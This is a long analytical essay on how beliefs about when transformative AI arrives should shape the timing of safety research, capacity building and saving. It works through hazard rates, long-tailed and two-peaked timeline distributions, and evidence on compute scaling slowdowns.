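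An unfinished project may also be worth something. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand incomplete research agendas to AI systems that could continue them. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. If an unfinished project keeps a quarter of its value when AI arrives first, the ratio for Kokotajlo's distribution falls from 1.8 to about 1.5 (own calculation). The argument applies better to research than to training, since a half-trained student would be of little use to an AI researcher. The argument also requires a period in which AI can do safety research and people can still direct it.

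### Ord's book and other slow projects

Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. There turned out to be time, and he now meets many people working on the largest risks who say the book inspired them. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another one, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to pay off. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, and then the book needs at least another year to have enough influence. On Ord's distribution, a new book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, while on Kokotajlo's March distribution it would keep about half. Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this hardly matters if the project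 would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

Few projects have such a large advantage. More generally, Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

His guess has to account for both the chance of finishing too late and his expectation that safety work will be less neglected in future. The table shows how many times as valuable as a one-year project a slow project must be to be the better choice. The last two columns assume, as in the earlier example of a growing field, that the value of an extra unit of work halves every ten years (own calculation).

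| Payoff time | Ord, lateness only | Kokotajlo, lateness only | Ord, with a growing field | Kokotajlo, with a growing field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

Ord's guess is right on his own distribution only if people's best slow options beat their best fast ones by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 3.2 about half the time. This is plausible, but he offers no data, and people who pick the option they estimate to be most valuable will often have overestimated it. People who hold Kokotajlo's March distribution should expect fewer of their slow options to be the better choice, especially those that take ten years.

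The time a project takes to produce useful results also depends on who starts it. An experienced researcher can start next week, but a funder must first find people to pay, and may need to set up an organisation or learn the subject. Forethought expects that, if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the safety field will be short of talented people rather than money, and will struggle to make good use of tens of billions of dollars before then. A researcher may therefore have time for a useful project when a new funder with the same timeline beliefs has very little.

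### When arrival may be months away

A probability of arrival in the next few months lowers the expected value of even a one-year project. The ratio S(1)/S(5) does not capture this, because it only compares projects that take at least a year. A safety measure that is ready today keeps almost all its value, so a one-year project has to be worth 1/S(1) times as much to beat it.

On Ord's distribution, a project that takes a year has to be worth only about 4% more than a measure that people can use immediately. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts gave a 35–65% chance of arrival in less than fourteen months. On those figures, the project keeps only 40–69% of its value and has to be worth 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the immediate measure (own calculation, assuming a constant hazard).

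Ord gave Wiblin the example of a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, while others expect it to take ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the earthworks, because if the eruption takes ten years and the town has only planned an evacuation, it will have wasted the time.

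The closest AI equivalent to the evacuation plan is probably what Forethought describes as detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques, such as a plan for using weaker, trusted AI models to monitor a stronger one. Such a plan is short-lived work, because it would need revising as AI systems change. A planner with the November forecasts should give it high priority, while one with Ord's distribution has less reason to keep it up to date this year, though she might still want a version that takes little effort.

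### Hedging and betting

In his essay, Ord distinguishes *hedging* against early arrival from *betting* on it. Hedging means putting somewhat more work into preparing for early arrival than its probability warrants, because the world would be least prepared then. People who bet on early arrival act as if it were certain and neglect everything else.

Ord thinks that governments, civil society and academics hedge too little. A minister who hears that experts disagree may choose whichever credible date suits her, or may wait for the disagreement to end. Ord expects it to last until the events themselves are close, when only hasty and blunt measures will be left. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have the opposite problem. They hedge strongly, and some may even be betting on very short timelines, since he sees many more appeals for work aimed at those than at long ones. He is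 unsure, because nobody has a full picture of what the community is doing. He told Wiblin that governments were making the bigger mistake.

The share of current work aimed at early arrival isn't enough to tell whether the community is betting, because even a hedge may require a very large share. Suppose a field can do 100 units of work now and will do another 300 if AI comes late. It gives early arrival a 20% chance, its returns are logarithmic, and each unit helps in only one of the two cases. The best plan makes the total work for each case proportional to its probability, so early arrival should get 20% of 400 units, or 80. Those 80 must come from the 100 units available now, so the field would put 80% of its current effort into a case it considers 20% likely. Late arrival would still receive 320 units in total (own calculation).

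The answer changes a lot if some of today's effort can go into capacity building. If each unit spent on it now produces k units of work when AI comes late, and none when it comes early, the best amount of current work on early arrival is 20 + 60/k units. This is 80 if k = 1, as before, but 40 if k = 3 and 26 if k = 10 (own calculation). A community that puts 80% of its effort into early arrival could be hedging sensibly if it has few ways to grow, but would be close to betting if it is passing up projects that would multiply its effort tenfold.

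Fear of regret can distort the balance between preparing for early AI and pursuing slow projects, in either direction. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried that it discouraged people from preparing for early arrival. The work of somebody who gives early arrival a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it will very probably look like a waste afterwards, even if it was the right choice. Ord now thinks the same fear puts people off slow projects, because they imagine spending years on something that AI suddenly makes obsolete. He points out that feeling like a "chump" afterwards does not show that the decision was wrong.

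Cotton-Barratt warned that if work on early arrival became too prominent and conveyed confidence that AI was coming soon, the field could look silly if AI didn't arrive by then. It might then struggle to get attention for scenarios where AI arrives later, which he considered more likely. He thought people could guard against this. One way is to present the work as a hedge.

Ord recommends that governments and the safety community make sure somebody is preparing for AI to arrive in each plausible period, while individuals specialise. People who are well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to spend a decade building an institution or rising to an influential post should not give it up just because AI might arrive first.

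## The long right tail

Ord's distribution gives a 10% chance that transformative AI is more than a century away, and Kokotajlo's March distribution put 10% on dates after about 2050. When resources compound, even a very small probability of a late date can determine the whole schedule, because resources left to grow for a century become enormous.

### How a small probability takes over a model

If timelines follow the lognormal curve with a median of ten years and a sigma of 0.8, and capacity grows by 8% a year indefinitely, the hazard rule implies that the planner should switch to direct work in about year 4.5. The table extends the same calculation far beyond that date, with the value of doing all the work today set at 1 (own calculation).

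| Year of the direct work | Survival probability | Resources compared with today | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 84% | 1.4 times | 1.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.2 times | 1.1 |
| 27 | 11% | 8.7 times | 0.9 |
| 50 | 2.2% | 55 times | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 3,000 times | 6 |
| 200 | 0.009% | 9 million times | 800 |

Waiting 50 years to switch to direct work is worth as much as switching in year 4.5, even though there is a 98% chance that AI arrives first. Waiting 100 years is worth five times as much, even though the planner never does any direct work in 499 cases out of 500. There is no best date, because some later date is always worth more.

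This happens because S(t) falls more slowly than any exponential. An exponential has a constant hazard, but the lognormal's hazard peaks at about 10% near year 10, drops to 6% by year 50 and 4% by year 100, and keeps falling towards zero. It eventually falls below any growth rate and stays there, after which the value of waiting rises without limit. This takes longer when growth is slower. At 2% growth, a long wait beats acting today only if it lasts more than about 940 years (own calculation).

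Mathematicians call such distributions heavy-tailed. Samples from them often differ by orders of magnitude (Nair, Wierman and Zwart, *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*), and some of these distributions have an infinite mean. For example, the power law S(t) = 10/(10 + t) has a median wait of ten years but an infinite mean wait (own calculation). A uniform curve cannot cause the problem because it ends on a fixed date, and an exponential curve causes it only if the growth rate exceeds the constant hazard rate.

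Few planners have any real opinion about the distant dates that most affect the result. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens considers someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years and a 95% chance within 300. He writes that a lognormal distribution then implies a 99.995% chance by the year 5000. The correct figure is about 99.95%, leaving a 1 in 2,000 chance that AGI takes longer. If resources grew by just 1% a year until then, that remaining chance would make waiting worth about four billion times as much as acting today (own calculation). This number is a poor basis for a plan because it comes from the formula for the curve rather than from anything the planner knows about the year 5000.

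Both published optimisation models limit the problem partly by using a cutoff date. Dickens ignores everything after two centuries, and Cook and Corlouer calculate their best schedules only up to 2100. On their curves with medians of 2040 and 2050, about 9% and 14% of the probability, respectively, lies beyond 2100 (own calculation).

The labour version of Dickens's model still ends in something like a runaway, with almost everyone eventually returning to capacity building. The long tail may not be the only cause, because the model also gives value to labour left over when AGI arrives. Adding people therefore remains worthwhile in the model even after the field has probably done enough research.

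### What stops the runaway

The next table adds one change at a time to the example with 8% growth. It shows when a long wait becomes as good as the best early date (own calculation).

| Change to the example | When a long wait catches up |
|---|---|
| None | Year 50 |
| Research loses 3% of its value a year | Just before year 60 |
| 2% yearly discount rate | Year 115 |
| 5% yearly discount rate | About year 470 |
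| Growth stops before year 50 | Never |

The strongest and most believable brake is that growth levels off. Money in the stock market might grow for a long time, but if a fund outgrows the world economy by five percentage points a year, its share of the economy rises about 150-fold in a century. Movements reach their limits much sooner. If Giving What We Can kept growing at its past rate for another 17 years, it would have over 50 million members (own calculation).

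A gradual slowdown in growth is enough to rule out a long wait. If the growth rate starts at 8% and halves every ten years, capacity never exceeds about 3.2 times today's level, which can't make up for the falling survival probability over a long wait. The planner should then switch to direct work after a little over three years, about a year earlier than with constant growth (own calculation).

Cook and Corlouer's growth rate levels off at 8.5%, roughly the historical return on shares in large American companies. In a simple model with constant returns, that rate would be more than enough for a runaway.

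The risk of other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, is also a reason to discount late dates. At Cook and Corlouer's rate of 2% a year, a success in 2100 is worth 21% as much as one in 2022. Across their range of 0.5% to 5%, that figure falls from 68% to 2% (own calculation). The discount rate is subtracted from the growth rate, so it only postpones the runaway if it is smaller than the growth rate.

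If other people solve the safety problem, the effect on the planner's schedule is the same as that of a catastrophe, because the resources she has saved for safety work are no longer useful for it. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% a year and the chance that someone else solves the problem adds another 3%, she should use the table's 5% row. Cook and Corlouer suggest raising the discount rate in this way, but admit that it is unrealistic, because the funder in their model would be taken by surprise when another group succeeded. They think the lack of outside research is probably the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. The model is least reliable when outsiders do a moderate amount of research and the funder's timing still matters. If they do very little, she can ignore them, and if they do a great deal, her own schedule hardly matters.

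The fact that research goes out of date does little to reduce the advantage of later work. It lowers the value of work in year 50, since AI may arrive decades after that, but it also lowers the value of work in year 4.5. If research loses 3% of its value a year, work in year 100 is still worth about three and a half times as much as work in year 4.5 (own calculation).

Ageing matters more if the capacity itself goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer guess that 1% to 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. Over the 28 years from 2022, that is a loss of roughly 4% to 16% a year (own calculation). They give 12% for both ends of the range because they divided by 38 years instead of 28. Suppose the planner is building a team whose skills apply only to today's language models. At the slow end of the range, her capacity's growth rate falls from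 8% to less than 4%, and she should switch to direct work after about two years. At the fast end, her capacity shrinks while she is building it, so she has no reason to delay direct work (own calculation).

### How far away the tail is often doesn't matter

If growth stops, a planner can also stop worrying about the exact shape of the far tail. Let capacity grow at the rate g until year T and then stay constant. The value of waiting until t is

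V(t) = exp(gt) × S(t) up to year T, and V(t) = exp(gT) × S(t) afterwards.

After year T, the first factor is fixed and S(t) can only fall, so the best date is T or earlier. Up to T, the value of waiting depends only on S(t) in those years, which depends only on how much probability lies before each date. Moving probability from year 60 to year 600 changes none of these numbers if growth has stopped by year 60.

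In the lognormal example, 8.5% of the probability lies beyond year 30. If growth stops in year 30, the planner should switch in year 4.5 whether that 8.5% falls in the 2060s or in the year 4000 (own calculation). Two people who agree about the next 30 years also agree on how much probability lies beyond year 30, so they can follow the same schedule even if they disagree completely about later centuries.

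This result holds only if the work lasts. If the planner must fund new work every year, as the retiree in Yaari's model must buy food every year, a more distant tail means her resources must last longer. With γ = 1, the share she should spend in the first year is 1 divided by the expected wait. That share is 7.3% on the lognormal, and it falls to 3.7% if all the probability beyond year 30 moves to year 200. A discount rate of 2% a year removes most of the difference, since she should then spend 9.1% with the original tail and 7.9% with the distant one (own calculation).

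Nobody can be certain that growth will stop, and in the lognormal example even a 1% chance of endless growth makes waiting 200 years worth eight units (own calculation). But safety work has a maximum benefit, because the chance of a good outcome can't exceed 100%. If each unit of work removes 1% of the remaining risk, doing the work in year 4.5 reduces the overall risk by 1.2 percentage points. Waiting until year 50 reduces it by 0.9 points, and waiting until year 100 by only 0.2, because AI will probably have arrived already (own calculation).

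The ceiling matters less to someone whose resources are tiny compared with the problem. If one unit of her resources removes only 0.01% of the remaining risk, they can grow several thousandfold before she gets near the ceiling, and waiting a century once again looks better than acting in year 4.5 (own calculation). She needs to rely on the other brakes, especially levelling off.

Cook and Corlouer found a more realistic case in which a funder should save for late arrival, even with a median of 2030. Their funder thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that AGI would go well if it came now, but expects the chance to rise steeply once she has done enough work. She discounts the future at 0.5% a year, and research is a good substitute for influence over AI companies. She can do little about early arrival, so she prepares for later dates, when her work could make a difference. On the 2030 curve in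 their main results, the chance of arrival after 2040 is only about 12% (own calculation). They found that saving for such late arrival was only occasionally worthwhile.

### A tail that is closer than it looks

The tail of Ord's own distribution is thick enough to affect ordinary plans. Its hazard averages about 2% a year after 2038. If resources grow at 4% a year, waiting more than about 22 years is worth more than acting at once, and waiting a century is worth about five times as much. Under the lognormal with a ten-year median, 4% growth would have to last for centuries to have the same effect. A 2% discount rate reverses the result for Ord's distribution, making a century's wait worth only about 0.7 times as much as acting at once (own calculation).

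A funder with Ord's views therefore needs to decide fairly carefully what her discount rate is and how long her investments can keep growing. These decisions matter much less in the near term to someone with Kokotajlo's March distribution, though his hazard of 6% a year in later years would also be lower than the growth rate of a fast-growing movement.

Ord has several reasons for keeping so much probability on late dates. He told Wiblin that companies have increased their computing power partly by spending more and by redirecting existing chip production towards AI, neither of which can go on indefinitely. AI systems keep mastering new benchmarks, but nobody knows whether they have one more layer of ability left to master or ten. He also expects a delay between the first extremely intelligent system and one that can do senior jobs well, because some experience takes calendar time to acquire.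 He puts this delay at six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

These are reasons to doubt that arrival must be close, but they don't show how to divide the remaining probability between, for example, 2050 and 2150. Some apply only to certain definitions of arrival. A system could be dangerous long before it could run a large company, so a planner concerned with AI takeover should not simply add the delay to her forecast.

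### What happens as the years pass

Statisticians call the average remaining wait the mean residual life. Under a lognormal, it first shrinks and then grows. *Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life* (Bradley and Gupta, 2003) derives an approximation for it at very late times, for a broad class of distributions. The table shows the mean residual life and the median remaining wait for a lognormal with a median of ten years and a sigma of 0.8 (own calculation).

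| Years passed without arrival | Average remaining wait | Median remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 11.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 20 | 13.8 years | 8.3 years |
| 50 | 20 years | 12 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 18 years |

If AI has not arrived after 20 years, the planner's expected remaining wait is as long as it was at the start. She has good reason to think the problem is harder than she had supposed, because an easier problem would probably have been solved by then.

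The hazard falls along with this change. At 8% growth, it drops back below the growth rate in about year 27, so a planner who still has room to grow should then return to capacity building. Her plan included this return from the first day. The possibility that she might face a longer wait in 2053 is no reason to build more today, because the survival probabilities in today's calculation already include it.

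By then, a planner will know much more than how many years have passed. Ord suggested to Wiblin that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may require further conceptual breakthroughs as well as better algorithms. That would be a good reason to lower the hazard. If instead AI had automated most research by 2034 and fallen just short of Ord's threshold, the hazard should rise, even though the same number of years would have passed. A planner should therefore treat the lognormal's later years as a rough plan and replace them when she has better evidence.

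### Ord's case for preparing for late arrival

The levelling-off result concerns how much to save, not what kind of work would help if arrival is late. In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035. He expects the US president, leading companies and main technologies to be roughly the same in 2028 as they are today. By 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next, and the technology may have changed as much as it has in the past nine years. At the start of those nine years, transformers, the design behind today's language models, did not yet exist.

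Several of Ord's examples concern who will be in charge of AI. A financial bubble could burst and ruin the companies that moved first. American restrictions on chip exports could lead China to build a strong chip industry of its own, since it would have had 13 years to do it. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut the West off from its largest source of chips. Unemployment might reach double digits and make people much more willing to regulate AI. Ord thinks changes on this scale are likely, though he doesn't forecast any particular one.

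The chance of arrival after the start of 2035 is about 62% on Ord's distribution and 30% on Kokotajlo's from March (own calculation). So even someone with short timelines in March had a substantial reason to care about arrival that late, although the November forecasts from Kokotajlo's group give it a lower probability.

Ord concludes from the comparison that people should be more open to approaches that would fail today and less keen on those that depend on details of the current situation. He also thinks they should be less ready to compromise their values to please the people who now control companies and governments, and should spend less time on the daily news about which AI company is ahead.

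Two other sources are consistent with his doubts about relying on today's leading companies. Forethought's research note on leverage argues that investing in the current front-runners is most valuable under short timelines, because a longer wait leaves more time for their valuations to crash or for rivals to overtake them. If influence fades by 25% a year, as Cook and Corlouer estimate, only about a tenth of the influence somebody has today would remain after nine years, compared with about three-quarters of today's research (own calculation). Both figures are guesses, but influence over a particular company seems easier to lose than knowledge.

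Ord told Wiblin that the longer AI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to replace companies at the frontier. He sees no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI with two years left, but it could be the most important thing to do with ten. Mass unemployment could also make slowing AI down a popular policy, which would open options that now seem closed.

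Ord uses a Cold War example to show that people can find new options when they have time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the number of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, but each needed proof that the other had kept its word. Eventually someone thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks many people who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the question. He would count such a treaty among the projects worth years of effort, along with alternatives to current alignment methods and institutions for a world with little work left for people.

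If AI arrives late, fields and organisations also have time for their growth to compound. Ord estimates that Giving What We Can's members have had thousands of times as much impact as he would have had alone. An organisation can also keep producing after it stops growing. In 2014, Ord gave the example of an organisation that goes from being able to raise $10,000 a year to $1,000,000 a year. If it stays at the higher level for a long time, he advised treating the change like self-improvement, where what matters is how early it happens.

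Such an improvement is worth its yearly benefit multiplied by the expected number of years left before AI arrives. Under the lognormal distribution with a ten-year median, an improvement that yields one unit of work a year is worth about nine units if completed in year 5 and about six if completed in year 10. In both cases, only 1.4 units come from after year 30 (own calculation). The case for founding an organisation now therefore depends mostly on AI arriving in the next few decades and does not require belief in a very long tail.

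Whether a late arrival deserves more weight than its probability also depends on how much anyone could change the outcome by then.

### The costs of a longer wait

Time can damage a movement as well as help it grow. Ord warns in the essay for Forethought that people who work on AI risk may have lost much of their power by 2035, because the public and politicians will have waited years for the dramatic effects these people described and decided that the idea was wrong. He advises people to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI takes a long time.

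Losing credibility would do the most harm to planners who had delayed in order to build capacity. Suppose a safety movement loses half its capacity because nothing dramatic has happened by year 10. In the lognormal example, waiting until then is worth 0.56 units instead of 1.11, so acting at the start would have been much better. A very long wait would not become as valuable as acting on the best early date until year 75, instead of year 50 (own calculation). The ordinary calculation leaves out this loss because it assumes capacity grows at the same rate however long the public has been waiting.

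A loss of reputation would also damage some of a movement's resources more than others. Money in an index fund would keep its value, but a campaign group could be left with little to show for a decade of work. Someone who expects a long wait might therefore prefer skills and savings to public attention, even if attention grows faster at first.

Plans can become outdated even if everyone stays committed to the cause. A proposal written around one company's safety policy is useless if the company fails, and a law drafted for today's training methods may not cover what replaces them. Planners can't know which details will change, which strengthens Ord's 2014 advice to build resources that people can redirect later. But a movement that gains political influence by committing itself to one government or company may find it hard to transfer that influence to the next.

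## Beliefs with two peaks: soon or much later

Some people believe that transformative AI will arrive either within a few years or decades from now, and that the years in between are less likely. Their probability distribution is bimodal, meaning that it has two peaks, whereas a distribution with a long right tail declines gradually after its peak. A planner with this belief has to prepare both for an arrival that may be too soon for capacity building to help and for one so distant that capacity building could multiply her resources several times.

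### Telling two peaks from one

A skewed curve has only one peak, however long its tail. Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution, for example, peaks in 2028 and extends past 2050 without rising again.

Disagreement between people can also look like a two-peaked belief. Ord's essay for Forethought contrasts the forecasts of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. A chart of many such people's forecast dates might have two peaks even if each person's distribution had only one.

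Someone who trusts both camps has to combine their distributions into a weighted average, called a mixture. The mixture has two peaks only if its parts are narrow compared with the distance between them. For example, an equal mixture of two lognormals with medians of 4 and 19 years has two clear peaks if each has a sigma of 0.4. If each has a sigma of 0.8, the late part is already substantial while the early part is still fading, so the mixture has a single peak (own calculation).

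Most published forecasts are of the wide kind. Ord shows three from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil, for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same shape and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks a mixture of the three is a reasonable view to adopt.

### The argument for a drop around 2030

The usual reason for expecting AI either soon or much later is that the growth in computing power behind recent progress can't last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a well-known version of this argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), where he wrote that it is "either this decade or bust". Rose-Hulman's slides, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), show the same phrase as a heading in an earlier essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner.

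Companies had been increasing the computing power used to train leading systems more than fourfold a year, and Patel argued that limits on chips, electricity and money would end this growth by about 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where researchers would already have made the easiest improvements. He concluded that the yearly probability of AGI then "craters", though he admitted that "bust" was only a catchy way to describe a lower chance per year.

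*Will we have AGI by 2030*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours last updated in October 2026, explains the limits in more detail. The computing power available for AI is growing about threefold a year, partly because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, has been moving its most advanced production lines from phone chips to AI chips. AI chips already take about half of that capacity, so their share can only double once more. After that, TSMC would need new factories, and the machines for them come from a single supplier, ASML.

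Even at full capacity, ASML might make only enough machines to increase world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year. According to the guide, two years' worth of progress would then probably take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly. The guide's estimate for the turning point is 2028–2032.

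A commenter under *A bear case*, an essay by Thane Ruthenis, argues that great commercial success would not delay the slowdown for long, because each further increase in scale costs many times more than the last. The commenter expects the slowdown between 2028 and 2034, and therefore thinks each year before about 2030 is more likely than each year after it.

If AGI requires an unknown number of further tenfold increases in computing power, and a planner thinks each increase is equally likely to be the last one needed, then the yearly chance of AGI (the density) is proportional to the number of tenfold increases per year. That number is 0.48 if computing power triples each year and 0.18 if it grows by 50%, so a slowdown from the first rate to the second would cut the yearly chance to a little over a third of its earlier level (own calculation).

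Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reached a similar conclusion about METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, they projected that AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

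Their result depends on two assumptions. The first is that software alone will not drive an intelligence explosion. Such an explosion might make a slowdown in computing power irrelevant. The second is that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, but 80,000 Hours reports that the doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024. Growth in training computing power did not speed up to match, so some of the progress must have had another source.

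### What it takes to make a second peak

A slowdown explains why the density would drop after 2030 but not why it would rise again later. Patel called AGI timelines "very lognormal", and a lognormal has only one peak. According to Ord's essay, Patel also said that a single-peaked curve by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours roughly represented his own uncertainty.

The current 80,000 Hours guide gives a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives after that but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else, including a wait of decades. If the first period ends with 2029, the probability density is about 12% a year until then, 5% a year from 2030 to 2035 and lower afterwards, so this belief has one peak. The hazard rate falls much less at first, from about 16% to 12% a year, because the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived is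 also smaller by 2030 (own calculation).

A planner's beliefs have a second peak only if the planner expects something to make arrival more likely later than it was just after the slowdown. A breakthrough that has the same chance of coming each year, if it hasn't come already, gives a constant hazard, so the density declines steadily. But a new approach that has to pass through several slow stages might be nearly impossible to complete in ten years and quite likely to succeed in twenty. Patel thinks the main obstacle is that today's systems cannot learn on the job as people do, and solving this might take such an approach. He expected a sudden jump in the systems' usefulness once researchers solved it. He gave even odds that this would happen by 2032, which is too soon for a long gap between the peaks, but someone who thought the problem much harder could reasonably expect one.

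Delays outside research could have the same effect. If governments agreed to halt frontier development for ten years, the chance of arrival would be low during the halt and could jump when it ended. A war over Taiwan could stop the supply of AI chips until other countries built new factories, though 80,000 Hours thinks that might take only a couple of years.

In most of these cases, the planner doesn't know how long the delay would last, which spreads out the later peak and puts some probability in the gap between the peaks. A belief with an empty gap is therefore an extreme case, useful mainly because it makes the effect on the schedule easy to see.

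### Whether scaling is slowing

So far, direct measurements show little sign of a slowdown at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. However, the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

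Leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than chip production grows for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would add chips each year and the chips would keep improving.

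Two other limits might matter sooner. Epoch AI estimates that training runs will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale takes about a year longer to build than the last, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035. That limit applies to a company's total computing power, but the company could still give a larger share of it to training.

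Financing has become less certain. *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, an opinion article in The Business Times, compares the boom to the railway manias of the 19th century and says the four largest cloud and internet companies will spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* notes that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter, down from a rate of 140% earlier in the year. If revenue kept growing by 50% a quarter, it would still increase fivefold in a year, so these figures are better evidence that investors are becoming nervous than that the money is running out.

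*Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a long-running Stanford study of AI, which concludes that scaling is hitting limits. Epoch's figures for training and capabilities don't yet show this. Both could be right if the limits are a few years off, as chip production suggests.

Companies might also slow down on purpose. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have published proposals for slowing frontier development and that Anthropic has put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. A six-week delay hardly changes a distribution measured in years, but a long, coordinated halt would change it a great deal.

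The main uncertainty is whether AI can make up for scarcer chips by improving itself. The November forecasts from Kokotajlo's group imply that it soon will. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam argues that today's self-improvement loop is probably too weak, because every improvement makes the next one harder. In the experiments he reviews, running many AI agents side by side solved problems faster but helped much less with harder problems. He admits that the data are limited and he may have to revise his conclusion.

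The evidence makes it plausible that the yearly chance of arrival falls after about 2030, provided AI has not begun to drive its own progress by then. It doesn't support a gap in which arrival is nearly impossible. A planner who believes in such a gap needs another reason, such as confidence that a slow breakthrough is necessary or that a long halt is coming.

### An example with a ten-year gap

Suppose a planner with such a reason spreads 40% of her probability evenly over the next five years and 60% evenly over years 15 to 35, and her resources grow by 7% a year. The table gives the value of doing all the direct work at each date, with constant returns and today's value set at 1 (own calculation).

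| Date of the direct work | Hazard rate | Survival probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Just before year 5 | 13% | 60% | 0.85 |
| Year 10 | 0% | 60% | 1.21 |
| Year 15 | 5% | 60% | 1.71 |
| Year 20.7 | 7% | 43% | 1.83 |
| Year 30 | 20% | 15% | 1.22 |

The hazard is above the growth rate from the start, so under the hazard rule she should do direct work at once. That is better than waiting any time up to about seven years, but it is worth little more than half as much as waiting until year 20.7. As under Kokotajlo's March distribution, a later date is better than the one the rule gives, here because her resources double at no risk during the gap between the two peaks.

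A planner who thinks AI will probably arrive either soon or much later should act now or be ready to wait a long time. A short delay is the worst choice. If she builds capacity for five years and then loses patience, she misses the early peak and gives up nearly all the growth she could have had before the later one.

She can justify waiting with ordinary growth. Any rate above about 3.4% a year is enough if it lasts until year 15, and growth at 7% needs to last only a little over seven years (own calculation). The century-long waits that can be optimal under a long right tail require much more sustained growth. Even so, some groups can't count on growing this much, especially if their support depends on the public expecting AI soon.

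Acting now is better than waiting only if the early peak holds more than about 67% of the probability. Under constant returns, even someone who puts 60% on early arrival should still wait (own calculation).

The median is almost useless here because a small change in beliefs can move it by ten years without changing the best date for direct work. With 49% of the probability in the early peak, the median is 15.4 years away, and with 51% it is 4.9 years away. At exactly 50%, every date from year 5 to year 15 splits the probability in half, although the planner is sure AI won't arrive in that period. The best date for direct work is year 20.7 in all three cases (own calculation).

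### Dividing the work between the peaks

Few safety groups should do nothing for twenty years. With diminishing returns, the planner should again spread her work out, this time between the two peaks.

For short-lived work, the density p(t) replaces the survival probability S(t) in the retiree's spending formula. If γ = 1, the best amount of work in year t is proportional to exp(gt) × p(t). Each unit set aside today grows to exp(gt) units by year t, so the share of today's resources to set aside for that year is proportional to p(t) alone (own calculation).

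In the example, she sets aside 40% of her resources for the first five years and 60% for the later period. By year 5, her resources have fallen to 85% of their starting level. If AI has not arrived by then, she stops direct work and rebuilds her resources to 1.7 times their starting level by year 15. She then does about twice as much work per year as in the early period, and nearly eight times as much in total (own calculation).

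Lasting research favours an earlier start, because results from the first five years are still useful in year 25. Suppose a planner gives early arrival a 40% chance, and the value of research depends on the logarithm of the total done before arrival. She can do some today and the rest in year 15, when each unit she has held back will have become 2.86 units. The best share to use today is 0.4 × 2.86/1.86, or about 62% (own calculation). So a planner who thinks late arrival more likely may still want to do most of her lasting research now.

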